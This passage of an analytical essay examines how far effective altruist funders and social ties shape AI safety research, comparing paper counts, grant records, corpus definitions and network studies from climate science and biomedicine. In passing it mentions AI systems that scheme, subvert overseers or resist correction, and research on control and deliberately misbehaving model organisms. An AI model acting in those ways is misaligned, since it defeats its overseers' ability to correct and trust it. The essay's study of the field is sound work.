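That connection is a reason to check the results, which is easy to do because the team has published its code, its data and the classifier's reasoning for each paper. It is hard to say which way a bias would run, since a donor might like to see that it has funded much of the literature or that the field no longer depends on its support.

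Some grants pay for training long before anyone writes a paper. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which reproduces the text of a 2025 grant, records £845,790 from Open Philanthropy for a programme that teaches engineers the machine learning skills needed for alignment work. A graduate who publishes from a university two years later has little reason to mention the programme, and even less to mention its donor. Other grants combine research with training. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* shows that later in 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a research non-profit, to expand its technical team and start an internship and fellowship programme.

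A programme's funding can benefit people outside it. Every MATS fellow receives about $12,000 for computing, according to the forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, and some of that money went into datasets. Anyone who later uses one of those datasets will cite the paper that introduced it but has no reason to acknowledge the fellowship.

Funding through a university centre obscures the donor in much the same way. According to the LessWrong genealogy, Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre at Berkeley $5.6 million over two years when the centre opened in 2016. A search of acknowledgements for "Open Philanthropy" would miss any doctoral student there who listed only the university.

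Regranting, in which donors give individuals a budget to pass on as they see fit, adds another step between donor and researcher. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four regrantors, among them Hubinger of Anthropic, gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an organisation that received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. The acknowledgements in a 2024 Timaeus paper might name Manifund, the platform that handled the money, while those in a later paper might name nobody outside Resolution.

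The form of a grant seems to affect acknowledgements more than its size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn set out to finance in 2019, is the second-largest philanthropy in the genealogy, with $144 million in itemised grants against Open Philanthropy's $177 million. But the tracker's team found that Open Philanthropy has about ten times as many acknowledgements as any other philanthropic funder. Assuming the fund was on the team's list, it received about ten acknowledgements at most. In 2026 its main round recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations. Staff of such organisations can give only their employer's name, whereas an academic with a project grant usually has to name the funder.

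Funders with different names can also share a donor. Manifund reports that Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in that 2026 round. A paper that acknowledges the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another that acknowledges Coefficient may both be partly funded by him, but a count by funder would treat them as unconnected.

### How far the errors could move the numbers

The team estimates that it missed around 10 percent of organisational affiliations, because the search covered only a hand-picked list, the affiliations on page one and the first stretch of the acknowledgements, and so would miss a credit deep in an appendix. If it missed acknowledgements at the same rate, the true count for Open Philanthropy would be about 133 papers instead of 120, or just under 6 percent. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about indirect funding.

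Missed matches are also unlikely to explain the decline. If a third of papers had remained linked in 2026, there would be 318 linked papers, and the search would have missed more than half of them. Two problems could still exaggerate the fall. A hand-picked list goes out of date, and the genealogy counts 24 new safety organisations in 2024 alone. The conferences also review papers anonymously, so any 2026 text from the submission stage would lack both affiliations and acknowledgements.

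Machine classification is another source of error. A commenter who checked the data behind a similar study, IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found that it missed about half of one Google DeepMind team's output and mislabelled two other papers. IAPS replied that its staff had reviewed the model's categories and corrected them where necessary. The tracker used a newer model and a different procedure, so its error rate may differ. Checking it against one well-documented team's publication list would be an easy test.

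Preprints and forum posts are the largest omission. The genealogy's arXiv search, which counts each paper once, finds 3,813 safety papers in 2025, while the tracker has 744. The two define safety differently, so the ratio of one in five is approximate. More importantly, the missing work probably differs from the work the tracker includes. The tracker contains just nine papers on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. That topic developed around Redwood Research, a non-profit that received $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023. Only five papers concern model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. If EA-linked groups publish on forums and preprint servers more often than university groups do, the 5 percent understates Open Philanthropy's direct role in the field as a whole.

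### Grant records and the claim that governments took over

Grant records come from donors, so they include funding that no paper acknowledges. The genealogy's main finding on funding is that government money overtook philanthropic money around 2023, when Britain and other countries set up AI safety institutes. Its author lists $763.6 million in grants up to mid-2026. By type, the entries add up to $415 million from philanthropies, $339 million from governments and $9 million from an industry fund. In this table, governments have given more than Open Philanthropy but less than philanthropies as a whole, so the claim can only hold for the years since 2023.

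Even for those years, it depends on counting budgets as spending. The author warns that some government entries are programme budgets, not money paid out. He names four: £100 million for the British institute, £59 million for ARIA (a British research agency), and multi-year programmes in Canada and Australia. At his exchange rates they come to about $255 million, three-quarters of the government total. Funders can pay out much less than they announce. The genealogy gives the example of the FTX Future Fund, an EA-linked fund that pledged about $160 million for its launch and had disbursed $18.7 million to AI safety when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022.

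Some of the money counted as government funding also comes from private backers. The entries for the British institute exceed its £100 million budget by about $34 million, which matches the size of its Alignment Project, a fund of just over £27 million. According to Manifund, the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and nobody has published how much each gave. The author himself notes an overlap here.

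The table understates philanthropic funding in recent years. It puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical safety at about $28 million, though the author notes that the organisation itself reports about $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026 after the table's June cut-off, puts the funder's 2024 commitments at $168 million, including security and "fieldbuilding" (training, events and new organisations). The figure for 2025 is $351 million, and Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

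The commitments for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, more than the total government money listed in the genealogy for any period. Like the government budgets, these are promises, so the comparison is fair in that respect. If governments did overtake philanthropy in 2023, they were behind again within a year or two. The surge should appear in the acknowledgements with a delay, because researchers submit grant-funded work months or years after the grant. The tracker's 5 percent mostly reflects the smaller budgets of earlier years.

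The genealogy's author lists other limits. His count of events partly reflects how thoroughly he collected them, and he searched recent years in more detail than early ones. His explanations of why money moved are his own interpretation. For a study of independence, the most serious limit is that the table has no separate column for the recipient organisation, which appears only in each event's description. You can add up how much a donor gave to interpretability research, but you can't match those grants to the papers without reading the entries one by one.

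### Matching grants to papers

Open Philanthropy's grant pages are better suited to this because each lists the recipient, amount, date and purpose, but they are incomplete. Manifund counted $409 million for 2025 in the public lists of Coefficient's two relevant funds, but three large commitments are missing: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The lists also change. One fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because someone had changed the dates or categories of some grants. Researchers who use the lists should keep a dated copy.

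Trace, a database that combines records from many donors, would save some of the work. Manifund, which built it, warns that an AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some fund totals are guesses. It also repeats Vipul Naik's caveat that his donation list, one of Trace's sources, is preliminary and not fully vetted. Weiss-Blatt used the same list for her half-billion-dollar estimate, so the caveat applies to her figure too.

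With these sources, an analyst could count the papers that Open Philanthropy's grantees led. The tracker's public files give the lead organisation for each linked paper, and the analyst could check whether that organisation had received a grant before the paper's submission date. The count needs a time limit, to exclude cases like OpenAI's 2017 grant, and a measure of how much the organisation depended on the money. American non-profits publish their revenue in tax filings, so the analyst could work out Open Philanthropy's share of their budget each year.

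The share of an organisation's income that comes from EA donors matters because many safety organisations have several funders. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, among 11 grantees that shared more than $5 million from a fund managed by an industry body. Apollo has also had support from a German technology investor's foundation. A yes-or-no label for EA money would be the same whether Open Philanthropy paid for 2 percent or 90 percent of an organisation's work. It would be better to report separate counts for papers that credit the donor directly, papers from organisations that get most of their income from it, and papers from organisations that have received any grant from it within the time limit.

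These counts would still miss funded authors whose papers mention no name on the list. The analyst could estimate the number of such papers from a random sample. Suppose the analyst draws 200 of the roughly 1,700 safety papers without a link and checks the authors' CVs and their employers' funding. If 30 of the 200 have an author whose fellowship or centre relied on Open Philanthropy when they wrote the paper, the rate is 15 percent, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. That would imply between 170 and 340 such papers. Together with the 120 that credit the donor, they would make up 13 to 20 percent of all the safety papers, several times the share found by text matching.

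## Papers and personal ties the records leave out

The estimate of 13 to 20 percent treats the conference tracker's 2,328 safety papers as the whole field. Other analysts define the field more broadly or narrowly, which makes the same funded papers a much smaller or larger share of it. Even the broadest definition would miss some influences, because a friendship, a forum thread or a piece of career advice can change what someone believes without producing a paper.

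### From 80 papers to 45,000

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023. ETO trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit a deliberately broad definition of AI safety. The prominent research clusters in ETO's previous count, *The state of global AI safety research*, include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).

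At the other extreme, IAPS counted 80 papers. It looked only at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and included only technical work on keeping AI systems from posing large-scale risks through misuse or accident.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed peer-reviewed work in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searching Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023. They looked for papers containing a term for AI or machine learning, a word starting with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "deploy". The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After screening the abstracts and reading the full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven. Among other conditions, a paper's stated motivation had to include a clear need for safe AI.

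Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group covers noise and outliers, such as corrupted images or wrong labels that make classifiers fail. The smallest covers undesirable behaviour, such as systems modifying their own code or resisting correction, and includes the papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues the older tradition of engineering safety.

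Some of that breadth comes from the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and control engineering, and one of the review's four vocabulary clusters features older classification methods such as support vector machines and random forests. The review also leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and much of the writing on existential risk appears there. Their result is good evidence about the peer-reviewed literature, but it doesn't measure how many people working on AI safety fear a catastrophe.

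To see how much a corpus's border matters, suppose that every corpus contained all 120 conference papers that credit Open Philanthropy and no other papers that credit it.

| Corpus | Papers | Share that credits Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked canon, *What holds AI safety together?* | 200 | 60% |
| Peer-reviewed literature, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 | 31% |
| Safety papers at three conferences, the tracker | 2,328 | 5.2% |
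| Safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | 1.9% |
| Global count, ETO | 45,000 | 0.3% |

A writer could use the same 120 papers to report that effective altruism's main donor supports most AI safety research or almost none of it. Small changes matter most at the top of the table. One reader of the Columbia students' post guessed that adding the papers listed on a few safety organisations' websites would bring the canon to 400 or 500 papers, which would cut the 60 percent share to between 24 and 30 percent.

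A wider search would find more funded papers as well as more unfunded ones, but the funded share would probably fall. For it to stay at 5.2 percent in ETO's corpus, about 2,300 articles would have to credit Open Philanthropy, nearly as many as the tracker's entire safety collection.

ETO's total is also uncertain. ETO estimates that safety articles make up about 2 percent of AI research, which implies roughly 2.25 million AI articles. If its model wrongly flagged one in 200 of the other articles as safety research, it would add about 11,000 false positives, a quarter of the safety total. ETO warns that false positives occur and calls its numbers estimates.

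The two ETO counts are also hard to reconcile. The first is 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, 40 percent of them with American authors, and the second is 45,000 for 2018–2023, 30 percent of them with authors at American organisations. If both are right, replacing 2017 with 2023 added 15,000 articles but only 1,500 with American authors. More likely, ETO's data or its way of assigning countries changed between the two counts. When used as a denominator, the total is best treated as an order of magnitude.

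### Choosing a denominator

Counting can't settle which work belongs to the field, because people mean different things by AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe three views. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats the field as a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

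Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that the field often works from one of the narrower ideas. Their examples include Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk.

The choice changes what a corpus can show about effective altruism. A corpus that follows the Safety Conception would look something like ETO's, though it would still leave out some work on power, legitimacy and justice for people whom AI has already harmed. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, uses a definition based on "unintended behavior", which seems to exclude deliberate misuse. An engineering corpus would leave out Bostrom's *Superintelligence*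 and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, because neither uses engineering methods. Critics would want to trace those works, so leaving them out would hide much of the circle's influence.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception because it explains what the field's usual topics have in common and would bring researchers on bias or privacy into policy discussions that now tend to neglect them. These are good reasons for organising a field that way, but the Catastrophic Conception is a better guide to the papers needed for a study of how researchers came to fear catastrophe.

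Even a corpus limited to narrow topics is a poor guide to what its authors believe. Of the 80 papers in the IAPS corpus, 31 are about improving human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful. A researcher who is concerned about AI risk but has published only on ordinary machine learning would appear in none of these corpora.

For this dispute, the denominator should therefore be a set of people. An analyst would identify concerned researchers from their public statements, then collect everything they have published on any subject. In an invented example, a corpus has 300 authors, 100 of whom are concerned researchers. EA ties are found among 60 of those 100 and 30 of the other 200, or 60 percent and 15 percent. Adding 700 unconcerned robustness specialists with no EA ties would lower the share of all authors with ties from 30 to 9 percent, but the rate among the concerned would still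 be 60 percent.

The comparison group changes from 15 percent to about 3 percent, so the analyst would need to match the two groups by topic and year, as in the co-authorship test. The analyst also needs to look beyond open letters for statements of concern, because organisations such as the Center for AI Safety collected the signatures and may have reached their own contacts first.

Some relevant research never becomes public. IAPS points out that companies may withhold safety work because it could help competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody wants to write the paper. Commercial pressure may also affect which conclusions companies publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. A former researcher there described a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be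 than for claims about its downsides. If that is typical, company papers understate how worried the staff are. But these recollections come from a single company and don't show how much it held back.

### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed (not the invented author of *Off-Switches*) and four colleagues at Princeton University studied how AI safety grows outside its published papers. Their article, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in First Monday in 2024, and Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about it in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed's team calls the people it studied an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

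Ahmed's team closely described four sites where the AI safety community forms. A talk notice from CITP, the Princeton centre where she worked, lists them as online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, she explains that the team started with the FTX Future Fund's grants and looked at who does this kind of work. Many of these people had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They tended to start with blogs and go on to a small canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*.

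Publication records would show only part of this. Someone who read all three books at 20 and published a first paper on interpretability at 26 might have no reason to cite any of them. Career advice can have an effect even earlier, when a student is choosing a subject. Applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Rejected applicants may have read the same material and reached the same views, but they have no fellowship to mention.

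Forecasts and prizes can also spread ideas in ways the records miss. Hundreds of people might adjust their expectations after reading the same forecast of when machines will match human abilities. If the forecast were wrong, they would share an error without sharing a co-author or funder. A prize competition can lead someone to spend weeks on an argument about AI risk, and an entrant who doesn't win has no payment to acknowledge.

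Ahmed's most useful observations are about people whose ties and beliefs don't match. Some FTX grants paid to release computer science professors from a semester's teaching. By her account, the professors saw the money as just another grant and didn't look into the aims behind it. An analyst who relied on acknowledgements would give them the same label as a committed effective altruist. Ahmed also kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Almost any data set would count them as members, but their membership is weak evidence of what they think about extinction.

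This kind of description shows that a route exists, but not how many people took it. The Princeton team doesn't estimate what share of concerned researchers came through forums, career advice or prizes. The team also started from an EA-linked fund, so it was bound to find EA's ideas among the people it studied, and it mostly left out other communities. It therefore gives no rate for comparison, such as the share of robotics researchers who chose their subject because of a forum or a fellowship.

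Later writers have sometimes drawn broader conclusions from the study than it can support. Wang credits the culture it describes with driving much of today's research and policymaking, which is a claim about quantity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote its statement that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. That description fits the people around the FTX grants much better than the researchers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 papers, most of whom wrote about problems like noisy data. Ahmed herself told Overthink that the community wasn't that big when her team started in 2022, though it was very well funded.

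Ahmed's article is also the work of a critic, and it appeared in a special issue on AI and power. The editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found many of the papers too negative about the community or too quick to generalise about people. The editors published the papers together, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Critics of AI safety object when that field relies on sympathetic reviewers in the same way. Ahmed's observations may still be right, but they are best treated as a careful informant's account.

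The same group has interviewed people who work on alignment about what they do every day and how they know they are making progress. Researchers could use similar interviews to estimate what share of concerned scientists became concerned by each route. They would ask a random sample of these scientists when they first took the risk seriously, what they had read by then, and whom they had talked to. Memories of such things are unreliable, so the interviewers should check the dates against old emails or posts where they can.

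### Friends, housemates and funders

Transformer's article on the field's insularity covers personal life, which neither papers nor grant lists record. Transformer depends mainly on Coefficient Giving for funding, so it has some reason to play down criticism of the donor's circle, which makes its criticism more credible. The article relies on interviews and examples, not a survey.

One example is METR, a non-profit that measures what the most advanced AI models can do. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people who used to work at Coefficient, at another EA-affiliated funder and at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, previously worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. A co-authorship network would show these links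 only if the people had also written a paper together.

According to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Some, especially in EA and rationalist circles, live with, date and talk online only with one another. These ties also affect hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited a team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

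The same habits affect what gets published and where. To join the Alignment Forum, an author has to earn the trust of its existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning conferences. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Transformer also reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his long *Harry Potter* fan fiction, with drawing them into the field, though few of them are likely to have cited the fan fiction in their papers.

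Close personal ties could lead researchers to make the same mistakes. Transformer quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They write that a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community produces most of these papers, and that those authors may read too much into their results. They compare the work to ape language research half a century ago, when enthusiastic scientists over-interpreted the animals' behavior. Their concern is that errors are correlated, but they don't estimate how strongly.

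One could reply that any small field looks like this. AI safety drew on a small pool of people and worked almost alone for close to a decade, so its members were bound to know one another. Academics marry each other often enough to have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs at the same university. Transformer makes both points and says that most people seem to handle the conflicts in good faith.

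Arithmetic supports the reply up to a point. If everyone knows 30 colleagues, about 10 percent of all possible pairs know each other in a field of 300 people, and about 0.1 percent in a field of 30,000. The smaller field looks a hundred times more tightly knit, although people in both fields know the same number of colleagues.

To show that AI safety is unusually close-knit, researchers would need to compare it with another specialism of about the same size and age, preferably one that also depends on a few donors. They could ask people in both fields whether they have lived with or dated a colleague, who recruited them, and who reads their drafts first. Suppose 40 percent of 200 safety researchers had lived with a colleague, compared with 15 percent of 200 people in the other field. The standard error of that 25-point gap is about 4 points, so the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.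 It might still arise because safety researchers are concentrated in a few expensive cities, so both samples should come from similar places.

Ties between donors and recipients matter more than other friendships because they could affect who gets paid for which conclusions. The best evidence would be a list of grants showing how often someone at the funder had lived with, dated or worked with the recipient, and how often that person had stepped aside from the decision. Funders hold some of this information in their conflict-of-interest records. A team with no money from those donors would have to ask researchers for the rest, since a researcher may hesitate to tell a fellow grantee who they used to live with.

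## Network tests of independence in climate science and biomedicine

A complete record of who had lived with, written with or paid whom would not show whether closely linked researchers make more mistakes than others. Researchers in two other fields have tried to relate such ties to reliability. In 2006 three statisticians told the US Congress that a close-knit group of climate scientists had produced studies of past temperatures that were less independent than they looked. In 2019 another team compared the ties behind thousands of biomedical claims with the results of separate experiments, which allowed it to check whether its measure worked, as the statisticians could not.

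### The hockey stick

Global thermometer records go back only to about 1850, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from proxies such as tree rings, ice cores and corals. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many proxies into a graph that eventually covered a thousand years of Northern Hemisphere temperatures. The graph is roughly flat for 900 years and rises sharply in the twentieth century, so it became known as the "hockey stick". The UN's climate panel featured it in 2001. Two Canadian critics, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, disputed the statistics, and the Republican congressmen Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield asked Edward Wegman, a statistician at George Mason University, to assess the criticism.

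Wegman, Scott and Said, in *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the ‘Hockey Stick’ Global Climate Reconstruction*, sided with the critics. Mann's team had used a form of principal component analysis, which condenses many data series into a few that capture most of their variation. An analyst should first subtract each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's team subtracted only its twentieth-century average. A simplified proxy with the value 0 from 1400 to 1901 and 1 from 1902 to 1980 has a variance of about 0.12 around its full-period average. Its mean squared deviation from its twentieth-century average is 0.86, about seven times as much, because 502 of the 581 years differ from that average by 1. The method therefore gives far too much weight to proxies with a modern upturn. When Wegman and colleagues combined one distinctively shaped series with 69 series of random noise, the method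 picked out that shape.

The argument about independence starts from the fact that reviewers at Nature missed the mistake. Editors often look for reviewers in a paper's reference list. In a small field whose members write together, they are likely to find people who have worked with the author, trust the author's earlier papers and share the same blind spots. Even if everyone acts in good faith, an error can then spread from paper to paper, with each new paper appearing to confirm it.

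Wegman and colleagues also checked which proxies twelve major temperature reconstructions had used, and found that most of the papers reused many of the same ones. They concluded that the papers could not count as independent verifications of one another. If two reconstructions each average ten proxies with equal and unrelated errors, and share six of those proxies, the errors of the two averages have a correlation of 0.6. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, twelve reconstructions with this correlation between every pair are equivalent to 12/(1 + 11 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent ones. This correlation comes from the shared proxies, whether or not the teams have ever met or written papers together.

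Studies that reuse the same proxies gain little independence by using different statistical methods. Wegman and colleagues showed that if most of the chosen proxies share a shape, simple averaging will also bring it out. Some reuse is hard to avoid, because few proxies with yearly detail reach back many centuries, and the early parts can rest on few samples. McIntyre and McKitrick noted that one disputed tree-ring series rested on a single tree for the years up to 1421.

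### A network drawn around one man

The co-authorship evidence is much weaker than the argument about data. In their summary, Wegman and colleagues write that at least 43 authors have direct ties to Mann. They built the network by collecting Mann's co-authors from an engineering database and then looking up whom those people had written with. The network has 43 members, including Mann, so the summary seems to count him as his own co-author.

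Everyone else in that network has a tie to Mann because only his co-authors were included. The invented group of Ahmed, Brandt, Costa, Dietz and Eklund shows how misleading such a sample can be. Among all five, 4 of the 10 possible pairs have written together, or 40 percent. A sample of Costa and Costa's co-authors has four people and 4 of 6 possible ties, or 67 percent. Dietz has written only with Costa, so a sample of Dietz and Dietz's co-authors has two people and 1 of 1 possible ties, or 100 percent.

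Wegman and colleagues also reported that Mann and six others formed a clique, a group in which everyone has written with everyone else. In a blog post, *Adventures in social network analysis*, the economist John Quiggin pointed out that all seven were among the 13 authors of a single 2003 article, which alone creates 78 ties (John Q, 2006). A reader replied that the remark about Mann's ties to everyone in the network only explained the diagram to a general audience. This is a fair reading of the chapter on the network, which states that the sample is centred on Mann. In the summary, however, Wegman and colleagues list those ties as a finding and immediately cast doubt on the "independent studies".

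Wegman and colleagues drew a second network of the 75 people who had published most on temperature reconstruction, a much better sample for their purpose. Mann was still central, but Simon Tett, another central author, had no direct tie to him, and neither did a group of five that included Peter Stott. Another group, around Martin Claussen, had no ties to the rest of the network. The summary omits these findings. Even this sample probably overstates how connected the field was, because people with many papers have had more chances to gain co-authors.

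Mann replied that any scientist who collaborated widely across disciplines would show a similar pattern, in a statement that a reader copied under John A's *Wegman report released* (2006) on the blog Climate Audit. Wegman had a student, Walid Sharabati, test this by mapping Wegman's own 101 co-authors. In his written answers to Congress, *Response of Dr. Edward Wegman to Questions*, Wegman contrasts his own "mentor" network, mostly younger colleagues, with Mann's "entrepreneurial" network of several tight groups.

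Comparing Wegman's co-author network with Mann's was a good idea, but the comparison relies on how two pictures look. Sharabati reports that 9.86 percent of the possible ties in Wegman's network exist, or about 508 ties. Of these, 101 connect Wegman to his co-authors and exist because the sample was drawn from his co-authors. The other 407 or so cover 8 percent of the pairs among those co-authors. Wegman and colleagues published no such figure for Mann, and one statistician would in any case be a poor standard for judging a whole field of climate research. Quiggin's informal impression was that larger research groups explained any difference between Mann's field and his own part of economics.

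Sharabati also found two dense clusters that reflected little collaboration. One was ten people credited on a paper to which they had contributed minimally, and the other was five people Wegman had named as co-authors because they took his course, though they wrote nothing. Sharabati deleted both groups from a later version of the network. Wegman and colleagues describe no similar deletions from Mann's network, where the 2003 article would have been an obvious candidate.

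Bart Stupak, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked what Wegman had done to prove or disprove that friendly reviewers had let errors through. Wegman answered that he could do neither because peer review is usually anonymous. He relied on his 38 years of experience in scientific publishing. He also said that he had not spoken to anyone who studied past climates and that, as far as he knew, neither had his colleagues.

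### Checking the temperatures

Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann checked whether the mistake mattered by redoing the calculation with the correct averages, and they found little change in the graph. Jay Gulledge of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change showed the corrected curve to Congress in his testimony, *Examining the "Hockey Stick" Controversy* (2006). Wegman's team had not recalculated the graph, and Wegman said that Congress had neither asked them to nor paid for it.

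Wegman rejected Wahl and Ammann's work for two reasons. First, Mann's CV listed him as a co-adviser on Ammann's doctorate, so Wegman thought the study could hardly be unbiased. Second, with the correct averages, the hockey-stick shape appears only in the fourth principal component of the North American tree rings, so it survives only if the analyst keeps at least four components. Wegman saw keeping four as changing the rules after looking at the data. The statistical objection deserved an answer. The doctoral connection is a reason to check the calculation, which anyone with the data could do, but not a reason to think it wrong.

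The US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published its own assessment, *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), a few weeks before Wegman's. The panel, led by the climate scientist Gerald North, agreed that Mann's averaging method was a poor choice but found that reconstructions without principal component analysis looked much the same. It had high confidence that the last decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years, but less confidence for the centuries from 900 to 1600. The panel found it plausible that the late twentieth century was the warmest such period of the millennium, and had even less confidence in Mann's statements about the 1990s and 1998.

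*War of words over new climate change report, 'hockey stick' model* (Mongabay, 2006) reports that Mann cited the panel in his reply to Wegman, and that Wegman said he agreed with its conclusion about the last 400 years. The panel also used evidence that does not depend on tree rings, such as borehole temperatures and glacier lengths. Using such evidence is a better answer to the argument about reused data than searching for authors who had never met.

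Later reconstructions drew on many more proxies. In 2019 the PAGES 2k Consortium, an international group of climate researchers, used seven statistical methods to reconstruct global temperatures over the past 2,000 years. The largest warming trends over periods of 20 years or more occurred in the second half of the twentieth century. All seven methods used the same collection of proxies, so their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of method, but weaker evidence that the data are reliable.

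Said, Wegman and two students turned the network analysis into a paper on styles of co-authorship, which *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis* published in 2008 and retracted in 2011 for plagiarism. Mashey (2010), in *Strange Scholarship in the Wegman Report*, accuses the original report to Congress of plagiarism too. He counts 35 of its 91 pages as mostly plagiarised and says that the copying often introduced errors. He also writes that a member of Barton's staff supplied much of the source material. Whitfield had told the first hearing that Wegman's team worked "completely independent of the Committee", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Questions Surrounding the 'Hockey Stick' Temperature Studies* (2006).

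Plagiarism is a good reason to distrust work that readers can't check, such as how someone compiled a list of authors. It doesn't refute the inference from close ties to shared errors, because a copied definition of a clique can still be accurate. The sampling problem would be just as serious in a paper that cited its sources properly. The argument about reused proxies doesn't depend on network analysis, so the retraction doesn't affect it.

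### Thousands of drug–gene claims

Even a flawless network analysis of climate scientists would have provided only one case. Testing whether close ties are associated with unreliable results requires many claims, from both close-knit and scattered groups, and a way to check which hold up. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) had both. The study covered claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the expression (roughly, the activity) of a particular gene in human tissue.

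The claims came from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, whose curators extract them from journal articles. The outcomes came from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed human cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how the genes responded. The two sources had 51,292 claims in common, from 3,363 articles. Danchev and colleagues found no mention of L1000 in these articles, so the outcomes had probably not influenced the claims.

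A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction. The replication rate was 55.6 percent, compared with a chance rate of 50.3 percent, estimated by shuffling the experimental results. The rate was 60.4 percent for the 41 percent of claims whose effects in L1000 were consistent across cell types, doses and durations. Among these claims, those with the strongest support, about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5 percent more often than chance, compared with 19 percent for those that mostly rested on a single paper.

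Two papers on the same claim reported the same direction 98.9 percent of the time when they shared an author and 88.9 percent of the time when they did not. Better work or shared habits could explain the ten-point difference, and the separate experiments are useful because the agreement rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

To measure independence, Danchev and colleagues compared every pair of papers on the same claim using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of authors the two papers share divided by the number of different people on both. Suppose Ahmed, Brandt and Costa write one paper on a drug and a gene, Costa and Dietz write a second, and Eklund writes a third. The first two papers share one of four people, so their coefficient is 0.25, and the other two pairs score 0. The independence score is

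IND = (*E* − *W*) / *E*

where *E* is the number of pairs and *W* is the sum of their coefficients. Here it is (3 − 0.25)/3, or 0.92. Danchev and colleagues calculated the same score for research methods and for cited references.

They measured centralisation with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if everyone has written the same number of papers on a claim and rises as a few people write a larger share of them. In the example, Costa has two papers and the other four authors have one each, which gives 0.13. One real claim with ten supporting papers, most of them by the same small group, scored 0.28.

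The main analysis covers 2,493 claims supported by several papers and with consistent effects in L1000. Danchev and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of replication change between the lowest and highest values of each measure. The last column of the table applies each odds ratio to a claim that would otherwise have an even chance of replicating.
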